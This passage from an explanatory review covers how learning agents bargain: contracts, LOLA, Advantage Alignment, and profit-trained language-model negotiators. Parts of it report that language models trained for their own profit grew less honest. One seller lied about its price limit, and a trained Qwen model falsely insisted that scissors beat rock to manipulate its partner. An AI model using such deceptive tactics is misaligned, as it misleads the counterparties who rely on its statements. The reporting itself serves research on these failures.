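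Ordinary training on the contract game was enough in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents. This is probably because the proposer may reject a good contract before any agent has learned to play well under it, which also makes early deals go badly in other two-stage games.

To avoid this, Christoffersen and colleagues split training into two phases, in a procedure they call MOCA. In the first phase, the program imposes contracts at random and the agents learn how to act under each one. In the second, it freezes that behaviour and trains the agents only to propose, accept and refuse contracts. The published algorithm gives the first phase nine tenths of the training, a split the researchers describe as arbitrary.

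The second phase also relaxes the requirement that everyone accept. The program picks two of the agents that did not propose the contract, and only their responses count. If seven agents each accepted at random half of the time, all seven would accept less than 1% of contracts, while the two chosen agents would both accept 25%. The rule gives the proposer more experience with accepted contracts, but it also makes agreement easier during training than under unanimity.

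With contracts, groups of all three sizes reached the best possible total in the prisoner's dilemma. In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, MOCA almost always did at least as well as joint training, and often much better. A joint learner can do worse because the number of action combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where separate training did best because the agents had enough space to stay out of each other's way. In the public goods game, ordinary contract training did better than MOCA, probably because investing everything is so easy to learn that early experience is already a good guide.

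These results show that self-interested learners can use contracts to increase their total reward, but they show little about how the learners divide it. Christoffersen and colleagues report only group totals, and the contracts in their experiments had no signing fee, so the proposer could not take the surplus as directly as it does in the proof.

The researchers also had to work out which behaviour each contract should reward. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) points out that paying for individual actions becomes complicated because an agent has to specify a payment for every combination of actions in every state. The paper instead calculates how much reward agents must exchange to resolve a dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating becomes the better choice for both agents if each gives the other more than a third of its reward.

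An experiment in *History Matters* (2026) reduces the contract to a single purchase. Two independent Q-learners take turns, and the active one can give up a small reward to give the other a large benefit. Neither agent ever helped when transfers were unavailable. After 5,000 training episodes with transfers, the waiting agent paid one unit on each turn, and the contract committed the active agent to help. The payment was fixed in size, so the agents did not have to bargain over the price.

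### LOLA: anticipating the partner's next step

Opponent shaping doesn't need an outside authority to enforce payments. It began with *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a method called LOLA.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ would stay the same. A LOLA agent tries to raise its reward after the partner's next learning step:

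V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).

It assumes that the partner is a naive learner with step size η, so that

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

If the step is small, the agent's reward afterwards is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

The agent can influence Δθ₂, because its own policy affects what the partner finds profitable. LOLA differentiates this expression with respect to θ₁ while treating ∂V₁/∂θ₂ as fixed. With one parameter per agent and a step size of δ, the update is

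θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)].

The term ∂V₁/∂θ₁ is the ordinary policy gradient. LOLA adds a term that multiplies how much the agent gains when θ₂ rises by how much raising θ₁ increases the partner's incentive to raise θ₂.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the added term is zero. The partner always earns 1 point more by defecting, and nothing the agent does can change that. In a repeated game, the agent can make its next action depend on what the partner does now. Let r be the agent's probability of cooperating after the partner cooperates, minus its probability of cooperating after the partner defects. Cooperating costs the partner 1 point now and earns it 2r points on average in the next round, so its net gain is

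2γr − 1.

LOLA pushes r up because a higher r makes cooperation more attractive to the partner, and the agent benefits when the partner cooperates. With γ = 0.96, as in the experiments, even a naive partner gains by cooperating if r is above 0.52. An agent that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move, has r = 1.

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs each of naive learners and LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Naive learners averaged −1.98 points a round, almost the −2 they would get if both always defected. LOLA agents, most of which learned tit-for-tat, averaged −1.06 with exact gradients and −1.17 with gradients estimated from sampled episodes.

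In the 40/60 game, the same method makes an agent tougher. If the agents demand 60 with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the first agent's average reward is 40 + 20p₁ − 60p₁p₂. A naive learner's gain from raising p₁ is 20 − 60p₂, and LOLA adds η × 60p₁ × 60 to it. The added term is always positive, because demanding 60 more often gives the partner more reason to demand 40. If a LOLA agent meets a naive learner, both start at 0.2, and all step sizes are 0.005, then after ten updates the LOLA agent always demands 60 and its partner always demands 40. The agreement wastes nothing, but the naive learner gets the smaller share.

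### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's second derivative takes a lot of computation. Two policies with 10,000 parameters each have 100 million pairs of parameters, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* gives this quadratic growth as the reason LOLA is impractical for language models. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque and colleagues derive a method that needs less computation, and the language-model paper adapts that method.

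The method uses *advantages*. An agent's advantage at step t, written A₁,ₜ for the first agent and A₂,ₜ for the second, is how much better the actions taken at that step are for it than its average prospects in that situation. Duque and colleagues assume that each agent maximises its own reward and chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the reward it expects to follow from the action. Since Q depends on what the other agent will do later, each agent can influence the other's choices. Up to an approximation, the result is an ordinary policy-gradient update with a modified advantage:

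A*ₜ = A₁,ₜ + βγ · (Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁,ₖ) · A₂,ₜ.

The sum covers the agent's own earlier advantages and gives more weight to recent ones. If it is positive, the partner's recent behaviour has probably been good for the agent. Benefiting the partner now rewards that behaviour, so the partner is more likely to repeat it. If the sum is negative, benefiting the partner would reinforce harmful behaviour, so the update favours actions that hurt the partner.

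For example, suppose a concession has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +1 for its partner, and βγ is 1. An ordinary learner becomes less likely to make the concession. If the agent's earlier advantages sum to +2, the modified advantage is −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent becomes more likely to make it. If they sum to −2, the modified advantage is −1 − 2 = −3, so the agent learns not to concede faster than an ordinary learner would.

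Duque and colleagues tested the method with small networks in their simplified division game. They made both agents' values public, had the agents submit claims simultaneously, and paid out after each of the 50 rounds in an episode. An agent can claim up to 5 of each item. If it claims p and its partner claims q, it receives the fraction p / max(5, p + q) of the item's value to it. When claims total more than 5, the agents therefore split the item in proportion to their claims, so bargaining cannot break down.

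With one item that each agent values at 5 and the other values at 1, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B claims only its preferred item | B claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims only its preferred item** | 5, 5 | 2.5, 5.5 |
| **A claims everything** | 5.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |

Naive PPO agents learned to claim nearly everything, so they earned low returns against each other. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well together, but naive PPO agents exploited them because they had not learned to retaliate. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by a program that always claimed everything. In a published example, two of these agents began by claiming too much and gradually moved towards cooperation.

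This is good evidence that the method can prevent wasteful divisions, but the game lacks several of the usual obstacles to agreement. The agents have no private values to conceal, and they cannot end up without a deal. They also lose little by being exploited. Against the program that claims everything, an agent that always cooperates averages 0.25 on Duque and colleagues' scale, compared with 0.30 for one that also claims everything. Training was also unstable, so the researchers selected the version of each agent with the best return at any point during training, which may make the method look more reliable than it is.

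The results also depend on β, which sets the weight of the partner's advantage. In Commons Harvest, another apple-gathering game, most agents trained with β = 0.5 ate greedily. At β = 1, they guarded their own bushes. At β = 2, they left enough apples for the bushes to survive and earned the highest return as a group, but greedy agents could exploit them.

### Access to the partner's rewards

Both methods require information that an independent learner does not have. LOLA uses the partner's parameters and the effect of those parameters on the partner's reward. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to estimate the parameters from the partner's behaviour. In the Coin Game, these agents took coins of their own colour about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for LOLA agents with full access. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

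During training, Advantage Alignment needs the partner's advantages, which depend on the partner's rewards. Once trained, the agent acts on its own observations. A designer who trains both agents has access to both sets of rewards, but two companies with separate negotiating systems would have to share their reward data or estimate each other's. Duque and colleagues made the values in the division game public because the comparison with PPO would otherwise have unfairly favored Advantage Alignment, so the experiment does not show how the method performs when agents have to infer each other's interests.

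*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reviews other methods that treat the partner's learning as a longer game, in which the shaping agent learns by trial and error how its behaviour changes its partner. One of these, M-FOS, outperformed LOLA-based agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it was hard to scale because it used two separate agents, one to play and one to shape. Its successor, Shaper, combines them in a single network with a memory.

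### When both agents try to shape each other

A LOLA agent expects its partner to adapt like a naive learner. If the partner is also a LOLA agent, each may wait for the other to give way. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes that it can shape the other without adapting in return.

This can hurt both agents in the 40/60 game. Two identical LOLA agents with step sizes of 0.005 settle at a 0.48 probability of demanding 60, compared with 0.33 for naive learners. Both demand 60 in 23% of rounds, and they average 36 points each, less than the 40 they would get by always demanding 40. Any small difference between them eventually leads one to demand 60 and the other 40. But if each assumes that its partner learns faster, with η = 0.012, and both start with a 95% chance of demanding 60, they move to demanding 60 every time and stay there, earning nothing. Naive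 learners starting from the same point would come to demand 60 less often.

Results in the prisoner's dilemma are more encouraging. Foerster and colleagues paired naive learners, LOLA agents and *second-order* LOLA agents, which assume that their partner uses LOLA.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
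| Second-order and LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

The LOLA agent exploited the naive learner, but both did better than two naive learners playing each other. Trying to outwit a LOLA agent lowered both agents' rewards, so neither had a reason to start an arms race. Foerster and colleagues note that they tested only gradient-based learners and that an adversary using a broader search might still exploit LOLA.

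However, the prisoner's dilemma does not involve a conflict over which agreement to choose. That conflict made LOLA agents from different runs lose half of their joint payoff in Bach or Stravinsky.

Later versions of LOLA correct some of its errors. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores a term that LOLA drops when it treats ∂V₁/∂θ₂ as fixed, and finds this term essential for stable learning. COLA instead has agents learn updates that remain consistent when both are shaping. Duque and colleagues prove that Advantage Alignment leaves agents at an equilibrium if they have already reached one, because the advantages of the actions they take are then zero. This makes the method more stable, but it does not move a pair that has settled on a lopsided deal towards a fairer one.

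With more than two agents, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a version of Advantage Alignment that sums the advantages of all the other agents. If an action helps one partner and hurts another equally, the two effects cancel out in the sum, even if only one of those partners had treated the agent well.

### Repeated play compared with contracts

Advantage Alignment relies on the sum of advantages from earlier steps in an episode. That sum is empty at the first step, so in a game with a single decision the method reduces to ordinary policy-gradient learning. Contracts can work in a single round, but they need someone to enforce the payments.

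*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated play with contracts in language models that had no special training for the task. Six models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. In the contract condition, every model proposed a contract and the models voted on which to use. The scores below are averages over all pairings, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

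| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single round, no mechanism | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Repeated play with changing partners and visible histories | 0.23–0.32 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Repetition helped much less when partners changed, even though the models could see their new partners' past behavior. A negotiator that relies on reciprocity may also struggle if it rarely meets the same partner twice. The comparison doesn't test opponent shaping, because none of the models learned from the games.

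The contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mutual defection, with everyone rejecting the contract, remains an equilibrium in their version. They note that some other contract rules can exclude such wasteful equilibria but lead to a more unequal division.

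## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning fail in the same way?

Most of the learners discussed so far started from random behaviour and learned to bargain by trial and error. A language model can already haggle before reinforcement learning begins. In experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, five off-the-shelf models each negotiated with a copy of themselves over the price of groceries, for up to six rounds. The two sides' price limits always left room for a deal, and the models reached one in 97.5% to 100% of negotiations, whether both sides, one side or neither knew the other's limit. By contrast, the selfish networks of Sunder and colleagues agreed in 88% of negotiations with their training partner and 59% with an unfamiliar selfish network.

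Pretraining on human text gives a model much of what those networks lacked, including a concept of price, an expectation that offers will move towards each other, and a shared language for explaining its terms. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* adds that the later stages of training instil human-like social norms. Two such models can make worthwhile deals from the first episode, so they avoid the early period in which learners starting from scratch learn that deals go badly.

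Pretraining doesn't guarantee agreement, though. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, untrained models bargained with a seller to buy products, taking alternating turns, and the talks ended if a buyer offered more than its budget. Qwen3-4B closed 52% of the possible deals, and the larger Qwen3-30B closed 73%. The near-perfect rates in the grocery experiments are probably due in part to the rules there, which turn any pair of compatible offers into a trade.

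### An advantage for the uninformed side

The untrained models agreed easily, but they did not divide the surplus as self-interested bargainers would. With all five models, Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that a party that alone knew both price limits got less than half of the surplus, although in theory it should capture most of it. When only the seller knew both limits, the price fell below the midpoint by 8% to 21% of the surplus, and when only the buyer knew them, it rose above the midpoint by 13% to 18%. The researchers attribute this to the informed party conceding towards an extreme opening offer from the other side.

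A rough calculation shows how this could happen. For rice, the seller's limit lies between 1.20 and 2.10 dollars, and the buyer's between 2.10 and 3.00. Suppose each side opens with the best price that the other might accept. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit asks for 3.00, but one who knows it asks for that limit, which is 2.55 on average. An uninformed buyer bids 1.20. If the informed seller and uninformed buyer then concede equally, they meet at about 1.88. This is below the average midpoint of 2.10 by a quarter of the average surplus.

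The informed models tried to mislead their partners. A second language model, GPT-5.2, read each transcript along with the true limits and rated honesty from 0, an outright lie, to 4, helpful even against the speaker's own interest. A score of 2 meant withholding information without misleading. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, where neither side knew the other's limit, a seller with a true limit of 1.32 dollars claimed that it could not go below 2.30, and it got 2.30. On average, however, such claims did not win the informed side a larger share. The informed side left profit unclaimed, and reinforcement learning could teach it to take that profit.

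### Training the buyer or the seller

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit. In one set of runs they trained the buyer and kept the seller fixed, and in another they did the reverse. The trained side knew both limits. Its reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if the two failed to agree within four rounds.

They used two policy-gradient losses, GRPO and CISPO. For each scenario, the program played out 16 negotiations, compared their rewards, and made the choices in the better ones more likely. GRPO stops pushing the probability of a piece of text further once it has moved by about 20% in one round of training. CISPO instead caps the weight of each piece, so every piece keeps contributing to the update. A small penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

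The table shows the changes from the untrained model, with prices and payoffs as fractions of the surplus.

| Trained side | Loss | Change in price | Change in own payoff | Change in honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

Each side learned to move the price in its own favor, and its honesty score fell even though the reward did not measure honesty. With CISPO, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer paid more than it would have on the open market.

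Training also lowered the seller's deal rate, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and by 28 with CISPO. Since a failed negotiation wastes its entire surplus, the pair lost at least that much of the total gain. The CISPO seller raised prices more than the GRPO seller but gained less from it, so it was probably asking for more than was good for its own profit. The buyer was frozen, so none of these losses can come from a partner learning at the same time.

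The training program may have encouraged such demands by replacing the 16 rewards with their ranks, from worst to best, to keep a few extreme results from dominating the update. Suppose a moderate offer always earns 0.6 of the surplus, while a tough one earns 0.9 in 60% of negotiations and nothing in the rest. The moderate offer earns more on average (0.6 against 0.54), but the tough one ranks higher 60% of the time, so an update based on ranks favours the tough one. Ranking accounts for only part of the effect, because when the researchers trained buyers without it, the change in price shrank only from 0.45 to 0.37 with GRPO and from 0.46 to 0.40 with CISPO.

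### One set of weights for both sides

In a third set of runs, the buyer and seller shared the same trainable weights. The program drew the information condition and the role at random, had the current model play against itself, and updated the model on that role's payoff.

This differs from independent learning, in which the buyer and seller have separate parameters. Let U_B and U_S be the payoffs of the two sides. Independent learners make the updates

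θ_B ← θ_B + η · ∂U_B/∂θ_B

θ_S ← θ_S + η · ∂U_S/∂θ_S,

while a shared model makes, on average, an update proportional to

∂U_B/∂θ_B + ∂U_S/∂θ_S, with θ_B = θ_S = θ.

The buyer's and seller's gradients now change the same parameters, so what the model learns as a seller can alter how it buys. For example, if it learns to name higher prices as a seller, it may also bid somewhat higher as a buyer, even though the prompt states its role. The two sides also share conventions because one model plays both, which should make agreement easier than between two separate learners.

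Each update counts only one side's payoff and treats the other side's offers as given, so sharing weights does not make the model prosocial. If the reward were the sum of both payoffs, every deal would score 1 whatever the price, and training would not favor a higher or lower price.

The jointly trained model did not settle at the midpoint. Playing against itself, it usually agreed on higher prices than the untrained model, by up to 0.19 of the surplus with GRPO and 0.23 with CISPO. The one exception was with CISPO when only the seller knew both limits, where the price fell by 0.04. Training strengthened the model more as a seller than as a buyer. Against an untrained partner, it moved prices in its favor by 0.09 to 0.27 as a seller, but by at most 0.12 as a buyer.

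The deal rate also fell by 4 to 16 percentage points when at least one side lacked information, both in self-play and when the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer. Total welfare, the two sides' combined gain, fell by 0.04 to 0.14 of the surplus. The main text attributes the largest loss to self-play. The appendix attributes it to the jointly trained CISPO seller facing an untrained buyer, and gives 0.08 for CISPO self-play in the same condition. The payoffs in the appendix support the second version, because that buyer lost 0.27 and the seller gained 0.13, a net loss of 0.14.

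In one negotiation over five kilograms of salt, the buyer's limit was 6.17 dollars and the seller's was 4.52. Before training, the buyer opened at its limit, the seller asked for 5.50, and they traded at 5.84. After joint training, the buyer opened at 5.50 and the seller at 7.00, and they settled in the second round at 6.50, which left the buyer worse off than with no deal. The messages were bland in both cases, and each side said it hoped for a fair price. The jointly trained seller's honesty score still fell by 0.24 to 0.43 when neither side knew the other's limit.

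Training the buyer and seller together reduced the number of deals less than training a seller against a frozen buyer did. That may be because the buyer was also learning and could start to resist high prices, but the runs also differed in what the agents knew and how much randomness the models used. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much a changing partner adds to the problem. We also can't tell what happens when a buyer and a seller from separate training runs meet, because the researchers tested their trained models only with untrained partners or with themselves. They trained only one base model, without step-by-step reasoning, and no agent remembered earlier negotiations.

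### Greed without breakdowns

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* shows more clearly what self-interested training does to cooperation. The researchers used three repeated two-player games. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. The second, Split No-Comm, was a text version of Duque and colleagues' division game, in which the agents claim hats, books and balls without talking.

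The third game, *Trust-and-Split*, adds private information and conversation. In each round, the agents draw different hands from rock, paper and scissors, and each sees only its own. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. They send each other one message and then claim coins simultaneously. The program divides the coins by the proportional rule from Duque and colleagues' game. Both hands and both claims are then revealed, so each agent can check whether its partner lied.

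If the agent with the winning hand always takes all the coins, each round produces 100 points and each agent averages 50. If both agents always claim every coin, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5. The split rule never requires the agents to agree, so these games can measure wasteful over-claiming but not failures to reach a deal.

The researchers first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on their own rewards, using GRPO in self-play. All of them ended at the greedy payoffs in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated somewhat at first, then stopped. In the two division games, the Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy level, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight to it. Training on a reward that favored selfishness evidently removed the cooperative habits the models had from pretraining.

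Unlike the trained hagglers, whose honesty scores fell, the greedy agents in Trust-and-Split told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin. A lie helps only if the listener acts on it, so an agent gains nothing by lying to a partner that claims everything regardless. When the researchers instead trained a Qwen model against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B, which often adjusted its claims to what it heard, the Qwen model began to profit after about 50 training steps. It sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the argument and claimed less.

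### Results with Advantage Alignment

The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-7B in eight runs with Advantage Alignment, which teaches an agent to treat its partner as the partner has recently treated it. The table shows average points per round, with the first agent's score first. In Split No-Comm, the greedy and cooperative agents followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the researchers trained both with GRPO, the greedy agent on its own reward and the cooperative agent on the sum of both agents' rewards.

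| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, both | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Two agents trained with Advantage Alignment reached 86% of the best possible total in Split No-Comm and 83% in Trust-and-Split. They lost little to greedy partners, while unconditional cooperators lost a lot. They also took advantage of partners that always cooperated. The researchers then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them for their own reward. The new agents learned to cooperate because they could not earn more by exploiting the frozen agents.

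This success depended on more than the formula. During training, the agents also played against stored copies of their earlier selves. Without these copies, their score in Split No-Comm fell to 82.7, the greedy level. Agents that had the copies but lacked the term for the partner's advantage became greedy in every run. In Trust-and-Split, the agents also needed a less noisy way of estimating advantages, in which the program compares several complete games with the same random hands. Without it, they scored 27.0.

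Training was also unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy behavior even with the full method. When the researchers applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model started producing malformed text.

### Training one negotiator for verifiable profit

Two 2026 papers report much better results from plain self-interested training, but in both only one side learns. They use *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, in which a program calculates the reward from the outcome and no human or model judges the conversation. In these papers, the reward depends on the price and the agent's limit.

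In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the buyer was Qwen3-30B and the seller was a fixed copy of the same model. They bargained for up to six rounds over real products from Amazon, 802 for training and 128 for testing. The buyer's reward for a deal was

(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|.

The buyer got a reward of zero for no deal and −1 for offering more than its budget or breaking the format. The program also stopped the seller from offering a price below its cost.

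Even with a fixed partner, the buyer went through a period of deadlock. During the first 12 updates, it learned to open with much lower offers. Between updates 12 and 20, its offers were so low that the seller often refused to deal, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point in training. The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly, and the deal rate recovered. Later it lowered them again, but this time it kept the seller talking and closed about 90% of deals. The researchers credit this to better persuasion, but they did not test whether the wording mattered or whether the buyer had simply learned how fast to concede.

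For a cologne listed at $70, for instance, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and jumped to $56 when the seller asked for $60. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then to $30, and bought the cologne at that price, which gave it 79% of the surplus. Over the whole test set, the buyer's share of the surplus on completed deals rose from 24% to 84%.

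Liu and colleagues trained a seller that negotiated with three buyers in private conversations. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it had to decide how to divide them. The buyers were frozen copies of a buyer that had been trained for profit in the two-party study. The seller's reward for a deal was its profit as a fraction of the profit at the list price, with a maximum of 1.

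The seller first learned not to sell below cost, then to close deals at almost any profit, and finally to question several buyers before settling on one. After training, it sold to the buyer with the highest budget in 99.5% of its deals, up from 57% before. As in the team game of Bachrach and colleagues, the seller had other possible partners, so it could more easily refuse a poor offer.

The table compares the trained agents with their untrained versions and with an off-the-shelf GPT model in the same role. That model is GPT-5.4 in the first two rows and GPT-5.1 in the others. The two studies measure reward on different scales, so the buyer's rewards are not comparable with the seller's.

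| Test | Deals: untrained / trained / GPT | Reward: untrained / trained / GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, familiar seller | 73.4% / 92.0% / 91.8% | 0.01 / 0.77 / 0.40 |
| Buyer, GPT-5.4 seller | 60.5% / 75.0% / 91.4% | −0.27 / 0.41 / 0.18 |
| Seller, three familiar buyers | 35.5% / 82.8% / 68.0% | −0.15 / 0.58 / 0.12 |
| Seller, five less familiar buyers | 73.7% / 70.7% / 95.1% | 0.06 / 0.54 / 0.40 |

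With partners like those from training, the trained agents made more and better deals. With less familiar partners, they still earned the highest rewards but closed far fewer deals than the GPT models. In the last test, where the buyers' opening offers and budgets followed a different pattern, the seller earned 77% of the list-price profit on its deals, but nearly 30% of its negotiations failed.

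The rise in the buyer's deal rate with the GPT-5.4 seller also hides a change in why negotiations failed. The untrained buyer exceeded its budget in 32.4% of negotiations, which ended the talks immediately. If this figure and the deal rate cover the same negotiations, only about 7% ended in ordinary disagreement. After training, the buyer never exceeded its budget, so the 25% of negotiations that ended without a deal were all failures to agree. Training had also taught it to hold out for a lower price, but the deals it gained by staying within its budget masked the ones it lost by holding out.

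### If every side trained for profit

A frozen partner makes the same concessions however often the learner exploits them, so training keeps rewarding a tough policy. If two companies each trained a negotiator against such a partner, the negotiators could end up like the two agents that both demand 60 in the 40/60 game.

This group's two studies come close to letting the two sides learn in turns. The buyer first trained against an untrained seller, and the seller then trained against that buyer. The trained seller learned to beat the buyer even though the buyer bargained hard. In one example, the seller's cost was $18.75 and the best buyer's budget was $38.37. The seller kept asking for the list price of $34.99, and the buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. This gave the seller 70% of the surplus, whereas this kind of buyer had taken 84%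 when bargaining with the untrained seller. The comparison isn't exact because the trained seller could also sell to two other buyers.

A third round of training might teach the buyer to stop giving way. Liu and colleagues leave to future work whether buyers and sellers that learn together would reach a stable outcome or go through cycles of extreme opening offers. Both sides would still have a reason to agree because a failed negotiation earns them nothing, and this incentive ended the buyer's deadlock during training. But only the buyer was learning then, so the seller still responded to better offers as it had before. If the seller were learning too, the buyer's higher offers might reinforce its refusals.

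Of these experiments, the joint training of Qwen3-8B is the closest to that situation, and it produced a moderate loss of deals rather than a collapse. But both sides shared their weights, so it is an imperfect guide to how two companies' negotiators would behave. The clash between unfamiliar selfish networks that Sunder and colleagues found is a more worrying precedent.

### Telling every party to be greedy

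Instructing untrained models to be greedy is a quicker way to make every side selfish. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated an earlier experiment of this kind with new models. Six parties negotiate over five issues in a building project, such as how tall a tower should be. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total it needs. After 24 rounds of talk, the leading party proposes a final deal. The deal succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the leader and one other party with a veto.

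By default, every party receives a prompt to cooperate and prioritise reaching a deal. In the other conditions, some or all parties receive a prompt to maximise their own score. The table gives the share of successful final deals. The GPT-4 results come from the original study.

| Greedy parties | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 85% | 81% |
| One that does not lead | 80% | 95% | 57% |
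| The leader | 45% | 50% | 27% |
| All six | 50% | 15% | 26% |

Agreement fell sharply for Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4 when every party was greedy. For GPT-4o mini it fell from 55% to 50%, a difference of one game, because Carrasco Pollo and colleagues played only 20 games in each condition. Surprisingly, agreement rose when one party other than the leader was greedy. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties made concessions earlier to accommodate it, but chance could also explain the rise. A greedy leader did more damage, probably because it writes the final proposal and can sacrifice the interests of parties whose support the deal needs.

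These results isolate over-claiming, since no party learns and none faces a partner whose policy is changing from game to game. But a model that is only instructed to be greedy gets no feedback when its demands prevent a deal, so it will make the same mistake in the next game. Training on profit would penalise that mistake, so it could teach six greedy parties to moderate their demands. It could also teach them tactics that a one-line instruction would not produce, such as the ten-dollar opening offer for the cologne. The default prompt also asks for a deal as well as for cooperation, so the comparison changes how strongly the parties are pushed to agree at all. A model trained on its own profit would still be rewarded for agreeing, but only to the extent that the agreement is profitable.
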